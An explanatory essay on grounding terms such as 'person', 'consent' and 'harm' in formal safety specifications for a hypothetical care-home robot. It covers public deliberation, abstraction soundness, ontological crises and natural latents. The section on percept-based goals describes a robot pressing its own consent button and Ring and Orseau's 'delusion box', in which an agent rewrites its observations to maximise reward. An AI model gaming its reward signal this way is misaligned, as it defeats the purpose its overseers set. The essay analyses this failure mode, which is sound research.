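Majority votes on what words mean can also contradict majority votes on cases. Suppose a resident dies in the night and the robot moves her body. She had signed a form agreeing to lifts but could not press the button. Three groups of equal size disagree about whether the robot lifted a person who had not consented.

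| Group | Is she a person? | Has she consented? | Did the robot break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| relatives | yes | no, because the form lapsed when she died | yes |
| residents | yes | yes, because the form still holds | no |
| staff | no | no, because the form lapsed when she died | no |
| majority | yes | no | no |

Each group reasons consistently. But if the home writes the majority's answer for each word into its specification, the formula classifies the lift as a violation, although two of the three groups think it wasn't one. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, call this the discursive dilemma. It matters for any attempt to turn deliberation into formulas, because a labelling function needs a separate answer for each predicate. Organisers have to choose between asking about words and asking about cases, and their choice can affect the outcome.

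The AI & Democracy Foundation's "Case Law for AI" project explores whether methods modelled on the work of judges would connect public deliberation to AI systems more effectively. A court usually develops the meaning of a term by deciding disputes one at a time and treating later cases like similar earlier ones. A care home's panel could do the same by ruling on lifts A to D and explaining its decisions. It would probably rule that the child in lift D is a person, and engineers would then know that their threshold is wrong without the panel having to write a better one. The engineers would still have to find variables that reproduce the rulings and extend them to new cases. The foundation's page doesn't list this project as part of the ARIA programme, although it is closer to the problem of grounding words than the projects the page does list as part of it.

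### When groups disagree about harm

Pooling people's judgements can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether it is harmful for the robot to approach a resident from behind without warning. Of the 900 who hear well, 10 per cent say yes, and of the 100 with poor hearing, 80 per cent do. That makes 170 people, or 17 per cent of the total, so the majority label is "harmless". Asking ten times as many people would make the figure more precise, but the label would stay the same because the answers would still be pooled.

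A predicate trained on such labels would classify the approach as harmless. If the developer kept the groups separate, the specification could treat an act as harmful whenever most members of any group consider it harmful. This grounding is conservative, and it can rule out more acts as the number of groups grows. If ten groups each objected to a different 5 per cent of the robot's tasks, the robot would lose half of them. The result would also depend on who defined the groups and on whether poor hearing was one of the recorded characteristics.

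Casper and Mindermann call disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". They think decisions are still possible, because voting and other institutions produce outcomes that people accept even when they disagree. Besides verification, they describe validation, which checks whether the specification itself meets the needs of users, developers or society. The majority label on approaching from behind could pass verification, and only validation that included people with poor hearing could reveal the problem.

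### Who is entitled to decide

In Dalrymple's plan, domain experts write the definitions. They know what the sensors measure and which errors are likely. An engineer who understands load cells can explain that a 20-kilogram threshold misses small children, but knowing this does not give her special authority to decide that missing them is acceptable.

In practice, developers already decide how to define these terms. Casper and Mindermann describe publishing "specifications" or "constitutions" for models as an emerging best practice for developers, and cite OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can correct a definition quickly, and publishing it lets outsiders criticise it. But a developer also gains from definitions that permit more uses of its product, and publishing them doesn't oblige it to respond to critics.

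Others would leave the decision to public authorities. Ye and colleagues, who built the learned predicates for robots, hold that normative decisions must come from the responsible institution. O'Keefe's project, which proposes building AI systems to follow the law, would similarly take many definitions from legislators and courts. Public authorities have a mandate that developers lack, but they can still choose the wrong variable, as the Australian government conceded when it gave up averaging. A law can also leave gaps, for example by requiring consent to a lift without determining whether a button press is enough.

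Proposals for consulting affected people differ on whom to ask. UVA School of Data Science's *Charting a safer path for AI* reports that Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan wants developers to involve community stakeholders early, because this makes harms much easier to identify before a release. The same article cites Ovadya on using a representative microcosm, a small group that mirrors the population. If one person in a hundred lives with a care robot, a random panel of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. A panel of care home residents would know far more about being lifted by a robot, but it wouldn't represent visitors or the taxpayers who fund the home.

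*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) offers a way to mix these positions. Its scale depends on how many of the roles in a decision belong to a democratic process and how many to an authority acting alone. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, for example level 2 for releasing a new model and level 4 for the rules used to train it. A process may also have a limited remit, such as setting rules that bind for only two years or until a model passes a certain test.

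In the care home, a sensible approach would divide the questions among the law, the residents and the engineers. The law settles that children are persons, so neither a panel's vote nor an engineer's choice of sensor should be able to exclude them. The law is less clear on whether a button press counts as consent, and residents know best whether they press it freely. Engineers can then choose the sensors, provided they report which people those sensors misclassify.

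### Objections to asking the public

Ordinary people can help write specifications without technical expertise if they judge examples instead of formulas. Few can read temporal logic, and a panel that approved a formula it didn't understand would only lend it legitimacy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases on which two proposed specifications differ, and a resident doesn't need to know temporal logic to decide whether a particular lift was acceptable. Like Amazon's service, the software is limited to the variables it has, so with only weight and warmth it would present lift D as "warm load, 18 kilograms". A grandmother on the panel might point out that this could be a child, so affected people can also supply knowledge that the experts lack.

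The time required is a more serious difficulty. Amazon's service extracted 1,968 variables from one long document, and a panel of 100 people who spent a minute on each would need about 3,280 hours. No organisation could do this for every system and every update. The varying levels of democracy and limited remits in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* reduce the burden, because a panel need only consider the few words whose definitions change who is protected. Someone still has to pick those words, and an organiser who thinks "full-time" is a technical term won't send it to the panel.

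Spending also reflects priorities. The £3.4 million for the six teams is less than 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million. On another page of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can produce proofs for real software and hardware. We would expect a large difference because proof tools are expensive to build. But Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about the use of AI in public deliberation, argues that the most important near-term investments are in democratic institutions rather than AI capabilities. It recommends that deliberative bodies hire or train staff who understand AI, and it calls for open public platforms so that these bodies depend less on private vendors.

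Organisers could also manipulate a panel without lying to it. They choose the cases, the experts who testify and the order of the questions, and the discursive dilemma shows that asking about words instead of cases can reverse a result. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* examines a language-model system that helps people with different views find common ground, and considers whether such systems could let more people take part while treating them fairly. But a mediator that drafts the common position can tilt it, and participants might not notice. The Carnegie Endowment's remedies include certifying how transparent the algorithms are and having third parties set safety standards. Ammann wants tools that record where each choice came from. An auditor could then trace a definition to the person or program that proposed it, but the record would not show which cases nobody raised.

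A company might also hold a deliberation mainly for show. Casper and Mindermann warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for including many views distract from bias and unequal power. An example would be a company that lets a panel set the risk limit but chooses the definitions itself. The panel would appear to control the system without having seen the most important choices behind it.

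The last objection is that some people are always left out. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberation among randomly selected citizens captures one aspect of democracy but has notable limits as a model of the whole. The political scientist James Fishkin also described a trade-off among broad participation, serious discussion and political equality, in which more of one tends to mean less of the others. A panel of 100 can discuss a definition carefully but gives nearly everyone else no say, while an online poll can reach a million people, most of whom will spend a minute on it. In the care home, the visiting child and a resident with advanced dementia couldn't take part in either.

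Supporters answer that the realistic alternative is usually a decision by a few engineers, which leaves out more people. The Carnegie Endowment calls for standards that preserve minority voices. Under such standards, a panel's report could record that most people with poor hearing objected even if the majority did not. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* acknowledges that the promise of such processes "outpaces current practice".

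People left out of a panel also need a way to challenge its definitions later. Ammann asks which institutions could keep systems open to challenge after deployment, but presents this as an unsolved problem. Being open to challenge would mean that the parents of the child in lift D could find out that the robot hadn't counted her as a person, and could require the home to reconsider the definition before the robot lifted anyone else her size.

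## Keeping a definition when the model is replaced by a finer one

Suppose the care home has decided that a press of the bedside button counts as consent, and the robot's world model has one variable for it, "button pressed". The home then replaces the model with a more detailed one, a change called refinement, which splits that state into a press by the resident and a press by a carer. The rule still forbids lifting a person who has not consented, but the old definition of consent doesn't specify whether a carer's press counts, because the old model couldn't represent who pressed the button.

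Common sense doesn't settle whether a carer's press counts as consent. The home may have installed the button so that residents could refuse a lift, in which case a carer's press isn't consent. Or it may have expected carers to press the button for residents who can't reach it. The engineer who wrote "consent = button pressed" didn't record what the home intended.

### Count both, count neither, or ask

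In an invented month, the robot's log contains 200 presses. Residents made 160, carers made 30 at a resident's request, and carers made 10 without asking anyone. The engineer can count both kinds of press as consent, count neither until somebody decides, or return "unknown" and have the robot ask the resident. The table assumes that residents can answer and that the robot understands them.

| Policy | Lifts she agreed to | Lifts she didn't agree to | Wanted lifts refused | Questions to residents |
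|---|---|---|---|---|
| count both | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| count neither | 0 | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| unknown, ask every time | 190 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| unknown for carers' presses only | 190 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Counting both keeps the robot working as before, so it is the likely result if nobody notices the split. Counting neither is the conservative grounding, but it would not help a resident who has fallen and wants to get up. The last policy requires the home to decide once that a resident's own press counts, which removes 160 of the questions.

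*Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) adds "unknown" as a third truth value for the propositions that label a model's states. In the most common version of this logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, even if Q is unknown. The care home's rule, G (lift ∧ person ⇒ consent), therefore stays true while the robot carries laundry. It becomes unknown only when the robot lifts a person after a disputed press, so a verifier that accepts only "true" would block that lift and no others.

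The same paper notes that in abstract models an unknown value can represent lost information, which is a reason to switch to a more detailed model. Switching helps if the home has no record of who pressed the button, but not if the record shows that a carer pressed it and it is undecided whether that counts.

### When a proof survives the finer model

An abstraction relation links each state of the detailed model to the coarse states that describe it. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to define a sound abstraction. Let X be the detailed states, with a rule f for how they change, and let A be the coarse states, with their own rule g. If a is the abstraction relation, the abstraction is sound when

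f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

with each side read from left to right. Taking a detailed step and then looking up its coarse description must never give a result that is missing when one looks up the description first and then takes a coarse step. The coarse model may allow moves that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. In the paper f and g return probabilities, but the idea is easier to follow with moves that are simply possible or impossible.

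Here are the two models of the bedside button.

```
OLD   idle ---> pressed ------------> lift after a press

lift without a press
                                      (no arrow leads here)

NEW   idle -+-> resident pressed ---> lift after her press
            |
            +-> carer pressed ------> lift after a carer's press
```

The relation links both kinds of press to "pressed", and both lifts at the end to "lift after a press". Every arrow in the new model then has a counterpart in the old one, so the abstraction is sound. If we replace each state in a run of the new model with its old description, we get a run of the old model. If a new run ended in a lift without a press, the matching old run would too, but the old model has no such run. The old proof that the robot never lifts anyone without a press therefore applies to the new model too.

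The home may now want to prove that the robot never lifts anyone without the resident's agreement. In the new model, a lift after a carer's press may break this rule, but the old model describes it only as "lift after a press", which counts as safe. The transitions still match but the labels don't, so the old proof doesn't cover the new rule. For a proof to carry over, every detailed state that is unsafe must have an unsafe coarse description. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under such a condition on labels and another on actions, a shield (a program that blocks unsafe actions) built on a learned coarse model is also sound on the real system.

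A proof can also fail because the old model lacks a transition. Suppose the new model splits "idle" into a normal state and one with a faulty relay, from which the arm starts lifting although nobody has pressed the button. The old model has no transition from "idle" to "lift without a press", so it was never a sound abstraction, and even the old rule is no longer proved.

Engineers can guard against leaving moves out of the coarse model by deriving it from the detailed one. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) describes coarse models that include a possible move between two coarse states whenever at least one detailed move connects the states they stand for. This can cause false alarms. If a coarse state merges a harmless state that the robot can reach with a dangerous one that it can't, the coarse model contains a path to danger that the robot can't actually follow.

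These coarse models can also mark a proposition as unknown in a state. The paper proves that a formula that is definitely true or false in the coarse model has the same value in the detailed one, while an unknown formula may turn out true or false. If the home had marked consent as unknown in the state "pressed", it would not have proved more than was true. But the engineer would have had to foresee the difference between residents and carers before any model included it.

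"Sound" has a somewhat different meaning in research on planning. According to *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), if a plan achieves a condition in a sound coarse model, then at least one detailed version of the plan achieves the translated condition. One working version is enough for fetching a cup of tea, but a safety rule has to hold in every version. The theorem also assumes that someone has already supplied a mapping that specifies what "consent" becomes in the detailed model.

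Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and they place models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics near the top. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Whether a carer may press the button for a resident depends on a decision by the home, which is even further from physics than facts about cells are.

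### Learned models that keep changing

People replace a hand-written model occasionally, but a learned model may change every time it trains on new data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that earlier guarantees hold only under their original assumptions, so developers have to work out which assumptions each update affects and which safety checks to repeat. Better task performance isn't evidence of safety, and the survey recommends testing the updated system together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback.

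An update can also make a model coarser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the system needs to choose between safe actions. If the care robot earns its reward for completed lifts, the reward doesn't depend on who pressed the button. A model that keeps only what predicts reward could merge the two kinds of press again after its next training run, and the home's new definition of consent would have no state to refer to.

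*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in which every setting provably meets a given specification. An update that stays inside the region keeps the guarantee. On benchmarks for continual learning and fine-tuning, the method preserved a model's earlier abilities at least as well as methods without guarantees. But it holds the specification fixed, so it could be used to prove that an updated robot still waits for a press, while the home would still have to decide whose press counts.

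Other work deals with models that have no named variables. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) notes that developers have to translate physical constraints into the model's latent variables. It does this with learned classifiers and calibrates their error rates with conformal prediction, a statistical method. If an update changes what the latent variables represent, a classifier trained on the old ones would need to be retrained and recalibrated. The care home could reuse its old recordings for this only if they show who pressed the button. A log that contains only the word "pressed" would train the new classifier on the old definition.

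In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, describing the abstraction as a "continuously maintained contract" between the learned model and the real environment. The agent would keep estimating how far its model differs from reality and update its safety certificates accordingly. In one example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contains no forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of the difference are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment.

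In another of Delgrange's examples, a blocked corridor invalidates part of the specification. A language model rewrites the specification, generates a matching world model, and submits both to a verifier. The verifier can find contradictions between the two, but there would be none if the rewritten specification counted every press as consent.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, in which software watches for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hands control to a trustworthy backup system if it finds any. An approval could also cover a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Expiry dates would suit definitions too, because reviewers could check at each renewal whether the new model distinguishes cases that the old one merged.

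### De Blanc's ontological crises

The proofs above need a relation between the old and new models, which somebody has to supply. The question of whether a program could construct it goes back at least to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of that model. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it can't plan until something resolves this. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent with a classical physics model whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no reference to atoms.

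De Blanc considers only models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends out one of a fixed list of actions, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives one of a fixed list of sensor readings. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

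To translate the goal, he looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. Because the match may be uncertain, φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of those old states, weighted by probability. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if the structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

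He therefore also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, predict there, and translate back. The best pair of maps makes such predictions as accurate as possible, which means minimising

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

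D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero if they are identical. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows the paper's prose description.

In de Blanc's worked example, the agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand in the right-hand cell. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, found several local optima, and reported the best map he found. The last column of the table adds a different goal, to stand in the second of the four old cells.

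| New cell | Old cell according to φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, which always come back as themselves, but the new middle cell does so only about 28 per cent of the time and otherwise almost always comes back as one of its neighbours. The example worked because the goal was at an end that the agent could see. Under the other goal, the middle cell has a utility of about one half, although nobody decided that standing there is half as good.

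When applied to the care robot, the method chooses a policy without asking anyone. Suppose presses by the resident and by the carer lead to the same sensor readings and the same lift, and the resident makes nine presses in every ten. Let φ send both kinds of press to "pressed", and let φ⁻¹ split "pressed" nine to one. Each model then simulates the other perfectly, so the total divergence is zero, the lowest possible value. The translated goal counts both kinds of press as consent. Only the states' names distinguish the resident from the carer, and the names don't affect the map.

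De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, calls it ad hoc, and says it needs too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover new sensors, different time steps or continuous quantities. Leaving out new sensors matters for robots, because new equipment is a common reason to replace a model. If the care home's new model relied on a new camera, the method would not apply. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

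More recent work judges a translation by the behaviour it produces. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes an account in which a goal means an ordering of policies from better to worse, so two differently written goals mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering. It also discusses changes to a world model that leave the best behaviour unchanged, such as omitting bike paths from a driving model because cars can't use them. The care robot's new model, however, allows a policy that the old one could not express, lifting only after the resident's own press. The old ordering doesn't include that policy, so it can't be the standard for judging whether the translation is right.

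### Diamonds and nuclear physics

A well-known example of the problem uses a goal that seems exactly defined. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains topics in AI alignment, describes an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and build an agent with unlimited computing power that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Its goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms that bond to four other carbon atoms.

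People who learned that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons would update their definition of carbon. An agent built to maximize diamond can't do this if all its hypotheses are about indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects, its simplest available explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating those effects and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. How it would behave is unclear, but it would no longer be trying to make the diamonds its programmers wanted.

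Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for the missing step, which is attaching an old goal to a new description of the world. According to the article, nobody has proposed a formula for this step, and the problem is likely to arise well before an AI system makes discoveries in physics. A system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of. Updates to learned models can already cause the same problem.

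A formula for rebinding would also have to decide borderline cases. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. They form the same chemical bonds but are heavier, and the original goal doesn't specify whether they count. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would include or exclude chimpanzees, even if the definition's writers never thought about them.

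The agent could ask its programmers, but the instruction to ask them has to identify them. If it describes them in terms of the old model, the same problem returns. For example, an agent that looked for programmers made of indivisible carbon atoms would find none. The care robot has a milder version of this problem, because it only has to know who is entitled to rule on carers' presses, and the home can write down a name.

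A critic who commented on the article blamed the difficulty on its example, arguing that writing out a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it is a dead end. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The critic still accepted that it is hard to make agents care about things in the real world. The reply is persuasive about finding the programmers, because who they are is a matter of fact. It helps less with carbon-14, because the agent could know everything about the atom and still not have decided whether to count it.

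### Defining goals by percepts alone

A goal would survive any change of model if it referred only to the agent's percepts, the signals it receives, because the list of possible signals stays the same when the agent adopts a better theory of what causes them. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel.

De Blanc rejects defining the goal by a reward signal because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects. An agent with such a goal may manipulate whatever produces the signal. In the care home, the rule would become "never lift unless the consent signal has arrived", and the robot could satisfy it by pressing the consent button itself.

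Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains a more formal version of this objection by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1 and the agent estimates that the device exists with probability P. Using the device is then worth at least P. If the agent earns an average reward of r without it, not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). With P = 0.95 and r = 0.8, using the device is worth at least 0.95 and not using it at most 0.81, so the agent deludes itself. If the device exists, the agent can raise P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. They don't apply to agents that seek knowledge, which would not consistently choose the device.

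Hibbard proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from that model. The designers can't know in advance what the model will look like, so they write specifications for the agent to match against it. They might specify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs. Because the specifications are separate from the model, the agent can match them again after each update. This avoids tying the goal to one model's variables, but the agent may find no match, and then it fails or keeps searching. A specification can also match too much. If consent is specified by a recording of somebody pressing the button, a carer's press fits as well as a resident's. Hibbard shows by examples that such agents don't delude themselves, but has no general proof.

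### Extending a concept from easy cases to hard ones

People could label the cases they are sure about instead of specifying a map or a description. From those labels, a program would learn to find the concept in the internal computations of a powerful predictive model, and then apply it in cases that people can't judge. This is called automated ontology identification. In the care home, the easy cases might be a resident alone in her room who presses the button, and one who doesn't.

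Some alignment researchers doubt that a safe program of this kind is possible. They argue that if one existed, it would have a consequence they find hard to believe. The program must never answer yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It must also go beyond its training data by answering yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

The program's makers can then add the new case to the training data and run the program again. Because its yes answers are always correct, they can combine the answers from all the rounds without introducing an error. If another useful round is always possible while cases remain, the process can stop only when the program answers every case correctly. A few labelled cases would then have produced a program that judges consent correctly in every situation, including those nobody has yet imagined.

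The researchers object that extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about, and that the labels don't contain this information. An atom-for-atom mirror image of a diamond would probably satisfy the diamond's owner. A mirror image of a dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. To treat the two cases differently, a program that had learned "diamond" and "healthy" from ordinary cases would need information about why people want healthy dogs. It would need the same information to stop in time, because it has to recognise when a concept no longer serves the people who use it. The researchers have no formal proof of impossibility, and their argument doesn't rule out people finding the concept by studying a model themselves.

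One reply is that the program could make progress forever without reaching the important cases. In each round, it might extend "consent" to presses that last one second longer, and never reach a carer's press. Ruling this out requires assuming that the program solves some fixed share of the remaining cases each round, which is much stronger than assuming it solves one.

Another reply is that no learning program can be sure that every yes is right, and small chances of error accumulate over the rounds, as they do over the steps of an imperfect world model. Defenders of the argument suggest training several programs on different kinds of sensor data and accepting only the answers they all agree on. But programs that learned from the same labelled cases may make the same mistakes, as Amazon's translating models can.

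A third objection is that repetition can't create information. One care home might let carers consent for residents while another doesn't. If every labelled case involves a resident who is alone, the labels are the same in both homes, so the program must treat a carer's press the same way in both. A yes would be wrong in one of them, so a program that never wrongly answers yes has to answer no, however many rounds it runs. Defenders respond that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary learning, since photographs of cats and dogs fit many definitions, yet people and programs learn the difference. But a program that sorts photographs is allowed some mistakes, while the argument about the care homes assumes that a yes must never be wrong.

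The program might instead detect that a case is unlike its training data. In all the labelled cases the person pressing was the resident, so a press by anyone else should raise an alarm. But a resident's first press with her left hand is also unlike the training data, and it should not raise one. To recognise which differences matter, the program would again need information about why the home asks for consent.

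The most practical reply is to stop trying to answer every case. The program could return "ambiguous" when a carer presses the button, and the robot could look for a plan in which the answer is clearly yes, such as waiting until the resident presses it herself. The robot would then need only a definition of consent that is clear in some cases, and a way to stay within those cases. Clear cases are easy to find for a diamond in a vault, but there may be none for a resident who can no longer press the button, and the home would have to decide who may press it for her.

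## Natural latents: variables that different models share

When the care home's new model split "button pressed" into two states, nothing in either model determined which one counted as consent. Other variables carry over more easily. Physicists measured temperature before they had a molecular theory of gases, and temperature has a counterpart in that theory. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in any other model of a certain kind. When these conditions hold, evidence in the world links the old variable to something in the new model, so a designer doesn't have to.

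Two theories can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. De Blanc addressed ontological crises by looking for a map between the states of two particular models. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask whether a single variable could be translated into every model that fits their assumptions, including models nobody has built yet.

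### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two modellers, Alice and Bob, predict the same observations and agree on how to divide them into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The parts could be this morning's sensor log and this evening's. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B. The theorem assumes that their predictions agree:

P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂)

It also assumes that each latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the two parts, a condition called mediation:

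P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. The other condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a variable that can be learned from almost any part of a system and that, once known, leaves distant parts nearly independent of each other. A bicycle's colour illustrates the first condition, since almost any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle shows it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

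The theorem is that the value of Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine the value of Alice's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if Alice's variable is a natural latent.

To see why, suppose Bob's variable has a value that leaves Alice's undecided between u and v. Given that value, the two parts of the data are independent, so X₁ would sometimes point to u while X₂ pointed to v. If u and v were equally likely, the two parts would disagree half the time. But redundancy requires them always to agree, so Bob's value must determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob may use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is what redundancy requires.

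The first half of the proof needs mediation only from Bob's variable and redundancy only from Alice's. The variable behind a safety term such as "harm" therefore has to leave enough evidence of its value in each of two parts of the world, but it doesn't have to explain everything they have in common. If Alice's variable also mediates, any other natural latent for the same two parts carries the same information as hers.

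### A coin flipped in two runs

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of entropy. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing one part, and ε_med be how far Bob's variable falls short of the mediation condition. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* restates the theory in terms of mutual information, where ε_med is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other once Bob's variable is known. The uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is then at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

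Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two runs. Alice's variable is the kind of coin, which starts with one bit of uncertainty. The runs are independent given the kind, so her variable mediates between them exactly, but redundancy depends on the length of the runs. The last column assumes that Bob's variable also mediates exactly.

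| Flips in each run | Bits left uncertain after one run | Most that Bob's variable can leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 100 | less than a millionth | less than two millionths |

With only one flip in each run, redundancy fails. The bound of 1.44 bits is uninformative because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with, and Bob could use the first flip as his variable without determining the kind of coin. With 100 flips, any model that explains what the runs have in common must in effect contain the kind of coin.

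A variable can also be too detailed. If Alice's variable is the exact sequence of the first 100 flips, it mediates, but about 72 bits of it remain unknown even given the second run. A model that tracks only the kind of coin has no counterpart for that sequence.

Wentworth and Lorell's example uses two runs of 1,000 flips of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Alice's variable is whether most of the first run came up heads. Knowing the second run leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, which make up roughly 6 per cent of the possible coins.

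This matters for safety rules because a small average can hide a group of cases in which the translation fails. The 0.13 bits in the table could mean that the answer is certain in 87 per cent of cases and a coin toss in the other 13 per cent, which in a care home could be the visiting children.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation alone determines some common quantity (redundancy) and the two observations are independent once that quantity is known. For example, verbal ability, as psychologists infer it from test scores, may explain why people's results on two tests are related. But if each test has a correlation of 0.8 with the ability, each leaves 36 per cent of the variation in ability unexplained, so redundancy fails.

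Psychologists infer such abilities by factor analysis. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) describes an indeterminacy in the factors that remains even when their number is known and their rotation is fixed. The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 that investigators tend to name factors and then imply that the factors have "a reality of their own" (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). The redundancy condition gives a way to check whether such a name is justified.

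### Testing "person", "harm" and "consent"

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to the words of safety rules. Applying them to "person", "harm" and "consent" is an inference from the theorem, and no published result confirms it.

"Person" is the best candidate for a natural latent, at least for its physical core. A living human body can be detected from cameras at the front and back of a room, from the sound of breathing, and from the warmth and shape of a bed. It also persists over time. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems whose state divides into a part that lasts and a part that the system soon forgets, and they expect the lasting part to be an approximate natural latent between earlier and later states. A resident's position at breakfast is little help in predicting her position at dinner, but she is a living human at both. A model that predicts both meals accurately,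 and explains what they have in common, would need some variable that captures this.

The result depends on which observations the models share. If a robot can sense only weight and warmth, those readings don't distinguish an 18-kilogram child from a basket of warm laundry, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a later model will. Uber's car had better sensors, but its label for the woman in Tempe kept changing while she remained a pedestrian. A label that changes like this lacks the fact's redundancy over time.

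"Harm" is a weaker candidate for a natural latent. A broken hip is evident from an X-ray, from the way a resident walks and from the surgeon's notes, so "injury" may qualify. But harm also depends on a default to compare the outcome with. No sensor records which default the author of a rule had in mind, so two homes could have identical logs but different defaults.

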